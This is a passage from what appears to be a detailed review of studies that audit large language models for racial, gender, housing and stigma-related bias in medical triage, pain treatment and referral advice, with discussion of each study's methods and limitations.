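| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 |

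An odds ratio of 1.63 is a moderate effect. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, they would refer about 29% of Black unhoused patients. Psychological therapy is a recognised treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, so many of these referrals could be reasonable. But a well-paid patient with the same symptoms would have as much reason to be referred.

The study ran each prompt once, so it did not measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It also pooled the ten models without examining how they differed, so one or two of them could account for much of the effect.

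Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, used 100 synthetic emergency cases and varied both how the patient was described and how much clinical detail was given. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese LLMs on 19 cases with 32 patient profiles, which combined sex, Han or minority ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. It ran every prompt 25 times, enough to separate the effect of a profile from ordinary variation between runs.

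### Pain treatment

No test can measure pain, so doctors have to interpret what patients say and do. US studies have repeatedly found that patients from racial minorities get less treatment for pain than white patients. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether LLMs reproduce this difference. They used 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model with a particular reasoning setting.

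The models read each case in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave a name that suggested them. Six of the cases were new, and 17 of the model configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, which a clinician wrote for an earlier study of bias. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. In the Q-Pain cases, they decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man with the same case.

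Across 58,080 answers, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the whole study. Equivalence tests showed that every difference in pain ratings was less than one point, which is half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. In the Q-Pain cases, the tests showed that 237 of the 238 differences were less than a quarter of a point.

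The results for opioids are less precise. In the Q-Pain cases, 9 of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid could have been larger than 10 percentage points. The first part of the study, with four models and six cases, couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points. So there is good evidence that these models rated pain about equally for all eight patients, but weaker evidence that they offered them opioids equally often.

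Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid to white men in 84% of answers and to Black men in 94%. The clinician who wrote the cases would have offered an opioid in all 50 cases, so if the difference is real, the model more often denied white men a treatment the clinician recommended.

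The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%, while the clinician recommended the low dose every time. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose in 31% of answers when a commercial provider ran it at higher numerical precision, but the software and prompt format also differed, so the precision may not be the cause. A hospital that audits one version of a model can't assume the result holds for another version.

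A pain audit can miss bias if its cases include the patient's own pain rating. In a pilot with such cases, the models repeated the rating in 61% to 100% of answers. An audit using those cases would have found no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain. The main cases instead described behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb.

The other problem was that one name accounted for nearly all of an apparent bias. Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than that of every other group. The study used two names for each group, and the model rated the pain of one white man, Greg Baker, lower than anyone else's. It rated the other, Todd Walsh, much like the rest. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the audit could have reported a quirk of one name as a bias against white men.

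### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that patients use in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They began on 9 January, two days after OpenAI announced the product, and published in February. Their team included Omar and others who worked on the 2025 audit.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 conditions, with every combination of four factors:

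- the patient's race, which the prompt stated only if the patient was Black
- the patient's gender
- an obstacle to getting care
- a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had one right answer, and the other half had two acceptable answers. The table shows results for urgent cases with one right answer and for all cases with two acceptable answers. Each cell shows the percentage without the factor, then the percentage with it.

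| Factor | One right answer: advice not urgent enough | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Two acceptable answers: advice shifted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
| Obstacle to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
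| Symptoms played down | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |

Race, gender and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out. In urgent cases, the odds of advice that wasn't urgent enough could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times as high for Black patients as for the others. There were 19 such answers for Black patients and 16 for the others, and each prompt ran only once, so the difference of three could easily be random variation.

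Of those 35 answers, 28 were about asthma attacks and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The race comparison therefore mostly reflects how ChatGPT Health handles one asthma scenario.

A relative playing down the symptoms had a strong effect, but only in the cases with two acceptable answers. The number of shifted answers rose from 8 to 32 out of 240, mostly towards less urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 answers to these cases were less urgent than the physicians would accept, so most of the shifts were from one acceptable level to the other. Even so, a relative's reassurance is a poor reason to wait a day when going to hospital at once would also be reasonable.

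### Criticism and replies

Most of the public attention went to another result, that ChatGPT Health's advice wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 answers to four vignettes, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. During peer review, a referee objected that so few cases couldn't support the claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. The referee replied that ChatGPT Health now seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested, and added that 960 answers aren't 960 separate tests if most of the variations leave the advice unchanged.

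Referees also thought the prompts didn't resemble real patients' messages and that the forced choice could distort the answers. The researchers said they kept the wording uniform to isolate the effects of race and the other factors. They argued that real messages would be less complete, so real error rates would probably be higher. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the test didn't reflect typical use.

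In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they ran the original 60 vignettes on six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 17% of answers with the original prompt, 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely, and 21% when the same messages ended with a request for a single letter.

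These results don't fully support either side. Free text looked worse, but every free-text answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so the LLMs grading the answers recorded these as "within 24 to 48 hours". In another test, with a different asthma case, free text looked much better for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose emergency care in none of 25 forced-choice answers but recommended it in all 25 free-text ones. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

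The six-model comparison used only the version with a man of unstated race and no other factor, so it did not directly test for racial bias. It showed that the format can change the advice an audit records by far more than the three-point difference between Black patients and the others. An effect of race found in one format may therefore be absent in another.

### Are women rated less urgent?

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how gender affects triage ratings, using real emergency records from a Boston hospital. They made 9,346 pairs of cases in which the patient's gender and first name changed but the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines stayed the same. Five models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a US triage scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

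The flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The study also reports the ratio of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent to flips in which the man was. Combining this ratio with the flip rate gives the signed difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip for each model.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points against women |
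| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points against women, not significant |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.5 points against men, not significant |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 1.8 points against men |

Nemotron's flip rate was almost four times Gemini's, but their signed differences were about the same size, in opposite directions. Ranking the models by flip rate would make Nemotron the most biased and DeepSeek less biased than Mistral, even though DeepSeek had by far the largest gap between women and men.

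A follow-up test suggests that most of DeepSeek's rating changes had little to do with gender. When the researchers replaced a patient's name with another from the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings changed, nearly the same share as in the main test. But these changes went equally in both directions, unlike those in the main test.

The study measured a noise floor for only one of its five models, Gemini. At a temperature of zero, 2 of 499 repeated prompts (0.4%) produced a different rating. The repeats ran through a different provider from the main test, so they may understate the variation between the original runs.

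DeepSeek's gap was widest for chest pain, where it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 flips and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was also high, at almost five to one. Women's lower average risk of a heart attack isn't enough to justify such a gap, as the earlier chest pain example showed. The pattern matches a known failing of doctors, who investigate and treat heart attacks less aggressively in women than in men.

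The models didn't simply copy doctors, though. In hospital data, the gap in deaths between women and men after a heart attack is widest among younger patients. Gemini's ratings showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but among patients over 65 it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man.

Young and Matthews's results may roughly agree with an earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, although they describe their effects as much larger. In the Bordeaux study, a model gave patients a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the record described them as female. Young and Matthews compare that percentage with ratios such as DeepSeek's 2.15 to 1. If the 2.1% is in percentage points, it falls between the gaps they found for Gemini (1.7 points) and DeepSeek (4.4 points).

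### Effects that are significant but tiny

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three models 705 dental X-rays with notes about a 42-year-old patient that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex. Across 25,380 answers, all three models showed statistically significant effects of race, but no shift on the treatment and prognosis scales was larger than 6% of one step.

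The largest difference was in Claude Sonnet 4.6's prognosis, which was 0.055 steps worse for Black patients than for white patients on a five-step scale. That is equivalent to about one patient in 18 getting a prognosis one step worse. A dentist wouldn't notice it in any single case, but it could add up over millions of patients if it were real and the models were widely used.

Some of the models' outputs changed even when no race or sex was stated. The study had two control versions, one with no demographic fields and one in which the fields read "Not stated". Adding the "Not stated" fields changed GPT-5.4's stated confidence for 369 of the 705 images (52.3%). Filling in those fields changed it in 45.6% of comparisons.

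The models also disagreed about the diagnosis. Without demographic details, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for about 84% of the images. Claude did so for 2.6% and usually chose deep decay instead. The dataset's experts had marked an impacted tooth in only 36% of the images, so for nearly half of the images, Gemini and GPT-5.4 must have named one that the experts hadn't marked. Saravi and colleagues didn't score the models' accuracy, but errors on this scale would matter far more to patients than the effects of race.

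### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Design and size | Main effect | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | 1,000 emergency cases, 32 backgrounds, 9 models, over 1.7 million answers | Mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than indicated | None in Mount Sinai's or UCSF's summary |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 100 clinic cases, 34 versions, 10 models, 136,000 answers | Odds ratios of about 1.4 to 1.6 for mental health referral in several groups | No, one run per prompt |
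| Young and Matthews, pain | 56 cases, 8 identities, 24 configurations, 58,080 answers | No significant difference across the study; pain ratings equivalent within one point | Yes, for every configuration |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 60 vignettes, 16 conditions, ChatGPT Health, 960 answers | No significant effect of race or gender; odds ratio of 11.7 when symptoms were played down | No, one run per prompt |
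| Young and Matthews, EQUITRIAGE | 9,346 pairs, 5 models, 374,275 answers including tests of other prompts | From 4.4 points against women to 1.8 against men | For one model, 0.4% |
| Saravi and colleagues | 705 X-rays, 12 versions, 3 models, 25,380 answers | Significant shifts below 6% of one step | No, but two control versions |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by attribute and decision. The largest effects are for housing, income and gender or sexual identity, usually on whether the model adds a mental health assessment. A model can add one to almost any plan without contradicting the rest of its advice. Pain ratings depend much more on the case, which explained at least 79% of the variation in each configuration's Q-Pain ratings in the pain audit. That audit didn't test housing or income, so its results are compatible with those of Omar's team.

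The measured effect of a label also depends on the comparison patient. Levartovsky and colleagues compared labelled patients with unlabelled ones, whereas the pain audit compared them with a white man whose race and sex were stated or suggested in the same way. If any social detail, whatever it says, makes a model more likely to mention mental health, that increase would appear as an effect of the label only in the first comparison. GPT-5.4's reaction to empty fields makes this plausible. A prompt describing the patient as employed and housed would be a better control for one about an unemployed or unhoused patient.

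Newer models may be less biased. In the 2021 study that introduced Q-Pain, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. In a later study using the same cases, current models showed no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests across the study. Young and Matthews suggest that developers have since trained models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex. But the two studies also used different prompts, and EQUITRIAGE found a clear gap for women in DeepSeek-V3.1, a fairly recent model. To isolate the effect of model generation, researchers would have to run the 1,000 emergency cases from 2025 on current models with the original prompts.

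The answer format could push the results in either direction. The pain audit allowed only a rating, a treatment choice and one sentence of explanation, and it didn't analyse the explanations. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs has more room to treat patients differently, for example by warning only some of them about addiction. The replication of the ChatGPT Health test shows that making a model pick from set options can also make its advice look worse than it is.

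Statistical significance also doesn't show how precise a study is. The dental study could detect a shift of less than 2% of one step, while the ChatGPT Health test couldn't rule out a sevenfold increase in the odds of a dangerous error. Counting the first as evidence of bias and the second as evidence of fairness would be misleading, because the second could have missed a far more serious effect.

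Finally, an audit can find bias only in cases where the advice could vary between patients. ChatGPT Health sent every patient with a textbook emergency to hospital, so race made no difference in those cases. In the pain audit, 9 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered an opioid to the white man at least 95% of the time, so they had little room to offer it more often to anyone else. Harder cases, in which doctors would disagree about opioids, might reveal differences that these could not.

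## Do illness history, stigma and writing style change recommendations?

Race rarely matters when deciding what to do about a cough, so an auditor can treat a consistent difference in advice between Black and white patients as a fault. But a past diagnosis is often a good reason to change the advice, since diabetes makes a foot wound more dangerous and an earlier blood clot makes a swollen leg more worrying. Counting every such change as bias would penalise good medical advice.

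A diagnosis can also mislead clinicians into blaming new symptoms on a condition the patient already has, an error called diagnostic overshadowing. Psychologists introduced the term in 1982 to describe how clinicians missed mental illness in people with intellectual disabilities because they attributed the symptoms to the disability. Doctors now often use it when a clinician has attributed physical symptoms to a mental illness.

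### Chest pain with a history of panic disorder

The 45-year-old from the first section has had a tight chest on and off for two hours. A history of panic disorder would make a harmless cause more likely, because panic attacks can cause chest tightness. But it should change the advice only if it makes a heart attack unlikely enough.

Suppose that 10% of 45-year-olds with this complaint have a heart attack or something equally dangerous, and that doctors would send anyone with a risk above 1% to hospital. The history changes the odds of a dangerous cause like this:

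odds after = odds before × P(panic disorder | dangerous cause) / P(panic disorder | harmless cause)

The odds would have to fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so panic disorder would have to be eleven times as common among people with harmless tightness as among people with a dangerous cause. If it were four times as common, the risk would still be about 2.7%. The two hours also make a panic attack less likely, since most attacks peak within minutes.

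| What the chatbot does differently after reading "panic disorder" | Reasonable or unsafe? |
|---|---|
| Names panic as one possible cause, but still says to call an ambulance | Reasonable |
| Suggests slow breathing while the patient waits for the ambulance | Reasonable |
| Reminds the patient to tell the crew which medicines they take | Reasonable, since some drugs interact |
| Suggests breathing exercises first, and an ambulance if the tightness lasts another hour | Unsafe, because heart muscle dies during the delay |
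| Stops asking about sweating, breathlessness or pain in the arm | Unsafe, because the answers could reveal a heart attack |

Another patient with the same diagnosis could need different advice. For example, a 22-year-old woman might have chest tightness that went away after ten minutes and felt exactly like the attacks she has had for years. If her heart tests were normal last month, a doctor might reasonably offer her an appointment instead of an ambulance. An auditor therefore can't write a single rule for panic disorder, and needs a clinician to decide which answers are acceptable in each case before the test begins.

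### Checking triage against what happened to the patients

Even then, clinicians may disagree about who should go first. In an October 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem by using real patients and knowing what later happened to them.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) used emergency records from two teaching hospitals, Stanford in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, to match pairs of patients who looked equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source LLMs were asked which patient was more likely to get worse and who should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance.

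The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate. A harmful change is one in which the model had chosen that patient and now switches to the other. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports these results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail:

| Added detail | Harmful changes |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Up to 9.4% of comparisons, with harm in every model and dataset |
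| Psychiatric history | Up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising wording instead of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harm |

At the highest rate for frequent visits, the label would move priority away from the patient who was about to get worse in 94 of 1,000 pairs. Rates differed a lot between models, so this figure does not apply to all of them.

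The last row of the table makes the others more convincing. If the models' answers had changed only because of extra words or random variation, adding a patient's race or insurance should have made them worse by a similar amount.

The result for wording is harder to interpret. Alexander describes the two versions as the same idea in different words, but UT Southwestern's examples also differ in content. One pair compares "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". Another compares a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day. Injecting heroin can cause overdoses and heart valve infections, which are reasons to see the patient sooner. A model that moved such a patient down the queue would be making a mistake, but the mistake could come from the facts, the tone or both.

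Using outcomes also has a limit. The researchers added the detail to patients they already knew would deteriorate, so lowering a patient's priority could only do harm. Adding that a patient's heart tracing was normal might also have caused harmful changes, even though a normal tracing is useful information. To find out whether frequent visits are useful information, researchers would need to compare the share of real frequent visitors who got worse with the share among other patients who looked equally ill. If the shares were the same, frequent visits would be no reason to lower a patient's priority.

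Deterioration is also an imperfect measure of who needed help first. A patient may have stayed stable because staff treated them at once, and would then count as the one who could have waited.

### One sentence in the notes

Medical notes often contain judgments about the patient as well as findings. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant" and "poor historian" as examples, and points out that staff can copy such terms from one note to the next for years. A chatbot connected to the record receives these terms along with the test results.

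*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how stigmatising language affects nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote one neutral case for each of four stigmatised conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each case with stigmatising ones of three types.

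| Type | Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

The researchers made 15 versions of each case, one neutral and 14 with different types and amounts of stigmatising language, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. They gave each version 128 combinations of name, age, gender and other personal details, so every model answered 1,920 prompts per condition.

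The models chose from four plans. The least intensive scored 0, the two in the middle scored 50 each and the most intensive scored 100. For the sickle cell patient, the least intensive plan was an injection of ketorolac, which is not an opioid, and the most intensive was 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. If a model picks the most intensive plan for half of the neutral prompts and a middle plan for the rest, its average score is 75. If stigmatising language changes the split to 30% most intensive, 60% middle and 10% least intensive, the average falls to 60, so the effect is −15.

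All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence caused a statistically significant change, and the effect grew steadily with four and then seven sentences. Expressions of doubt about the patient's symptoms lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because its diagnosis depends so heavily on believing what the patient reports, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Among the models, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most and GLM 5.0 least. The wording had far more influence than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

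The effect grows with each added sentence, which is good evidence against chance because random variation wouldn't produce that pattern. The study gives weaker evidence that the effect is general, because all the versions it tested came from only four cases.

Huang and colleagues say that only the framing changed, but some of the replacements also changed the facts. In the oxycodone example, "sometimes" became "frequently", and the replacement added that the patient ran out early. In another example, discomfort limited a test of the patient's movement in the neutral note, but poor effort was recorded in the stigmatising one. A doctor who believed the stigmatising note would have reason to doubt the test. The example about insisting that the pain is still a 10 changed only the framing, because the pain score is identical.

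The scores also measure how intensive the care is, which may differ from how good it is. For a man with obesity and a painful knee, the top-scoring plan was to order an MRI scan and refer him for surgery, which some doctors would consider excessive. Doing less because of a sneering remark is still wrong, but we can't tell from the scores how often the less intensive plan was worse.

The researchers also had the models fill in a questionnaire, designed for clinicians, about attitudes to the patient, such as how much they respected him. Scores fell sharply for every model and condition. Some of that fall reflects the content of the notes. Four of the ten questions ask how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff, and a model whose notes call him noncompliant has evidence on that point, even if the description is unfair. The models'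 answers to the treatment questions matter more to the patient than these scores.

LLMs can also find this language. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* trained a small Llama 3 model on intensive care notes. The model correctly classified 97.2% of held-out notes and 97.9% of notes from a second health system. It also found some stigmatising notes that the human annotators had missed. A hospital could use such a model to warn staff as they write, before anyone copies the phrase into the next note.

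### Favourable details change answers too

As the last section suggested, any mention of housing may change a model's recommendations, so an audit of how homelessness affects them should also test prompts that say the patient has "stable housing."

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) included both. The researchers gave ten open-source models 352 real records of children in an emergency department and asked for a rating on the Emergency Severity Index. They then added one phrase at a time, such as "no psychiatric history". In the prompt, they told the models to ignore housing, psychiatric history, substance use and similar details.

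Seven of the ten models gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so random variation couldn't explain their changes. The researchers left one model out of the audit because it gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of the children.

The detailed results cover Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a version of it that the researchers trained further on triage cases. For each phrase, the table gives a signed difference, which is the percentage of children rated less urgent with the phrase than without it, minus the percentage rated more urgent. A positive number means the phrase lowered priority more often than it raised it.

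| Favourable / stigmatised detail | Qwen2.5-7B: favourable | Qwen2.5-7B: stigmatised | Further trained: favourable | Further trained: stigmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing / unstable housing or homelessness | +17.6 | −13.1 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| No psychiatric history / diagnosis and past admission | +7.7 | −12.5 | +6.0 | −1.4 |
| No substance use / active addiction | +8.5 | +13.4 | +2.6 | −2.6 |
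| No recent emergency visits / several for similar complaints | +16.5 | +13.4 | +6.0 | +3.1 |
| Speaks English / needs an interpreter | +9.4 | −8.2 | +2.8 | +2.0 |

Each favourable detail led both models to rate children as less urgent on balance. An audit that left out these details would have been misleading in more than one way. Mentioning frequent visits lowered Qwen2.5-7B's urgency by 13.4 points, and the opposite phrase lowered it by 16.5. Without the second result, the first would look like stigma against families who keep coming back. The housing gap is 13.1 points when homelessness is compared with no phrase, but 30.7 when it is compared with stable housing.

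The exception is active addiction, which reduced urgency in Qwen2.5-7B by 4.8 points more than the phrase about no substance use. The further training reversed the direction of this difference. The addiction phrase mentions earlier treatment, which would be bizarre in a small child's record, so we may not learn much from this result about how the model would handle a real teenager with a drug problem.

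Except for addiction, the stigmatised details led to higher urgency ratings for children than the matching favourable details did. Omar's team found the same pattern for unhoused patients, but Jarrett's team found the opposite for psychiatric history and frequent visits. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The severity index rates some psychiatric crises as urgent in themselves, so a psychiatric history might raise a triage rating while lowering the predicted risk that the patient's body is about to fail. The studies also used different models and patients, and Jarrett's models had to choose between two patients. Neither study supports the claim that stigma always lowers priority.

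Raising one child's priority also makes another child wait longer. Some of these changes may still be sensible. Several visits for the same complaint can mean that earlier doctors missed something, and fear of violence at home, which led Qwen2.5-7B to rate 33% of children as more urgent, could be a reason to act quickly. Aljohani and colleagues therefore use "bias" only for changes with no clinical justification.

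Across all the irrelevant phrases added to cases, the further training cut the share of changed ratings from 16.0% to 5.3%. A model could achieve that by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added findings that should raise the urgency. When the added line said that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency in every case, compared with 86% of cases for the original model. For severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%.

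Bigger models and medical ones did no better. The ratings of GPT-OSS-120B and Google's medical model, MedGemma 27B, changed in about 41% of comparisons. The trained model's advantage may not extend to accuracy for every group, though, because it learned partly from nurses' ratings, which can themselves be biased.

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, applied the same idea to adults' records from Beth Israel Deaconess. A proxy variable is a detail that stands in for something else, as insurance does for income. With help from ChatGPT, Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each of 32 such variables and added them to the records of 220 emergency visits. GPT-4o mini then rated each visit on the same severity index.

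For three quarters of the variables, the favourable and unfavourable sentences led to significantly different average ratings. If none of the variables had an effect, chance would produce only one or two such results out of 32. Other variables moved the rating in the same direction with either sentence. Zhang concludes that the model was responding to certain words without understanding them, but the sentences often differ in more than one way, so other explanations are possible. For example, the ambulance sentence also says that the patient had trouble finding transport, while the private car sentence says that he recognised his symptoms promptly.

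A detail such as arrival by ambulance can disadvantage a group that the prompt never mentions. The model rated patients who came by ambulance as more urgent, and in the hospital's data, white patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive that way. If 40% of white patients and 30% of Black patients came by ambulance, and doing so raised a patient's chance of a more urgent rating by 20 percentage points, the average chance would rise by 8 points for white patients and 6 for Black patients. This 2-point gap would appear even if the model was never given anyone's race. A counterfactual audit that changed only race would miss the gap, because the mode of arrival would be the same in both versions.

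### How the patient writes

The way patients write also reveals things about them. In *The Medium is the Message*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed features of patients' messages that have no clinical meaning. They added typing errors and extra spaces, as someone with limited English or little typing practice might, and made the language more hesitant or more dramatic. Clinicians had already supplied the right answer for each case, so the researchers could check whether the AI's answer got worse when it changed.

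The changes reduced accuracy by roughly 7% in simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. The study covered four models and cases from cancer care, dermatology and general medicine. Messages in patients' own words were affected most.

Accuracy alone understates the harm that typing errors can cause. If they make a chatbot send five healthy people to the doctor and keep five ill people at home, both groups lower accuracy equally, but only the second may come to serious harm. For this reason Gourabathina, quoted in Medical Economics, wants researchers to look at the direction of a chatbot's errors. In the study, the wrong recommendations leaned towards managing at home, more so for women than for men. This gap remained when the researchers removed words that revealed the patient's gender.

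Hesitant or dramatic language is a less clean test of writing style than typing errors such as extra spaces, because it can also change the medical information in a message. A patient who writes that the pain "maybe" started yesterday has given the doctor slightly different information from one who is sure, and a patient who calls a headache the worst of their life has reported a warning sign of bleeding in the brain.

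The four models are now old. Tonneau and colleagues' study of racial cues, which included the newer GPT-5.2, found that the way a message signalled race, including through dialect, affected the answers more than the race itself. Style therefore still matters, but the 7% and the gap between women and men may not carry over to current chatbots.

Other people's opinions in a message can also change the advice. As the last section described, ChatGPT Health often shifted its advice when a relative had played down the symptoms. A wrong diagnosis from an earlier doctor might have a similar but stronger effect, because it comes with more authority. An auditor could test this with a patient who has a lung clot but whose last doctor diagnosed a strained muscle, comparing the advice with and without that diagnosis. The test would also need a version with a correct earlier diagnosis, because a chatbot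 that ignored all previous doctors would avoid this error but also ignore correct diagnoses.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also reports that patients who mentioned suicidal thoughts were shown crisis messages less often when they described a specific method than when they didn't. Doctors treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger, so this detail should have made crisis messages more likely.

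By contrast, OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot for doctors, tended to err towards more caution in a similar test (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*).

### Instructions written for one disease

Developers can also supply disease context by writing instructions for a particular condition or clinic, which can help a great deal when the patients match the instructions. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* tested 23 LLMs on judging how urgently a specialist in joint and immune diseases should see each patient. With a simple prompt, the larger and more expensive models were the most accurate. A detailed prompt written for the task substantially improved the smaller and older models, and accuracy no longer depended on price. The detailed prompt also cut the variance between models by more than four-fifths.

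All those patients had been referred to rheumatology, so the instructions suited them. A diabetes app has less control over who writes to it, so its instructions could help some users and mislead others.

A developer could measure both effects by testing each case with and without diabetes in the patient's history, under both the general and the diabetes instructions. Suppose the diabetes instructions raise the share of correct answers from 70% to 85% for diabetic patients' questions about their feet, but lower it from 90% to 80% for questions about chest pain from people without diabetes. If nine in ten questions were about diabetic patients' feet, overall accuracy would rise from 72% to 84.5%, and the average would not show that answers about chest pain had become less accurate.

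## Which stereotypes do models add to patients and advice?

A chatbot can give two patients the same recommendation but treat them differently in the rest of its answer, and an audit that records only the recommendation would miss the difference. Suppose two women have had a dry cough for six weeks, and a chatbot tells both to get a chest X-ray. It tells one that her cough is probably left over from a cold, but tells the other, who mentioned that she is Black, that she probably has sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs.

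A model can also stereotype by inferring a patient's group from a disease. If a medical teacher asks a model for example patients with sarcoidosis and it describes a Black woman nearly every time, students may not consider the disease when they meet a white man who has it. Inferring a group from a disease depends on a different probability than inferring a disease from a group. P(Black | sarcoidosis), the share of people with sarcoidosis who are Black, is substantial in the United States, while P(sarcoidosis | Black), the share of Black people who have the disease, is far below 1%.

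Statements about groups can go wrong in different ways:

| Statement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans." | Nothing, since it is true of the population |
| "Black people have thicker skin than white people." | It is false |
| "You're Black, so your cough is probably sarcoidosis." | It applies a true difference to a person whose cough almost certainly has another cause |

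A fact-checker would catch the claim about skin but might pass the one about the cough, because it is based on a correct fact. A doctor may use a group's risk when no better information is available, but only in proportion to the size of that risk.

### From a disease to a patient

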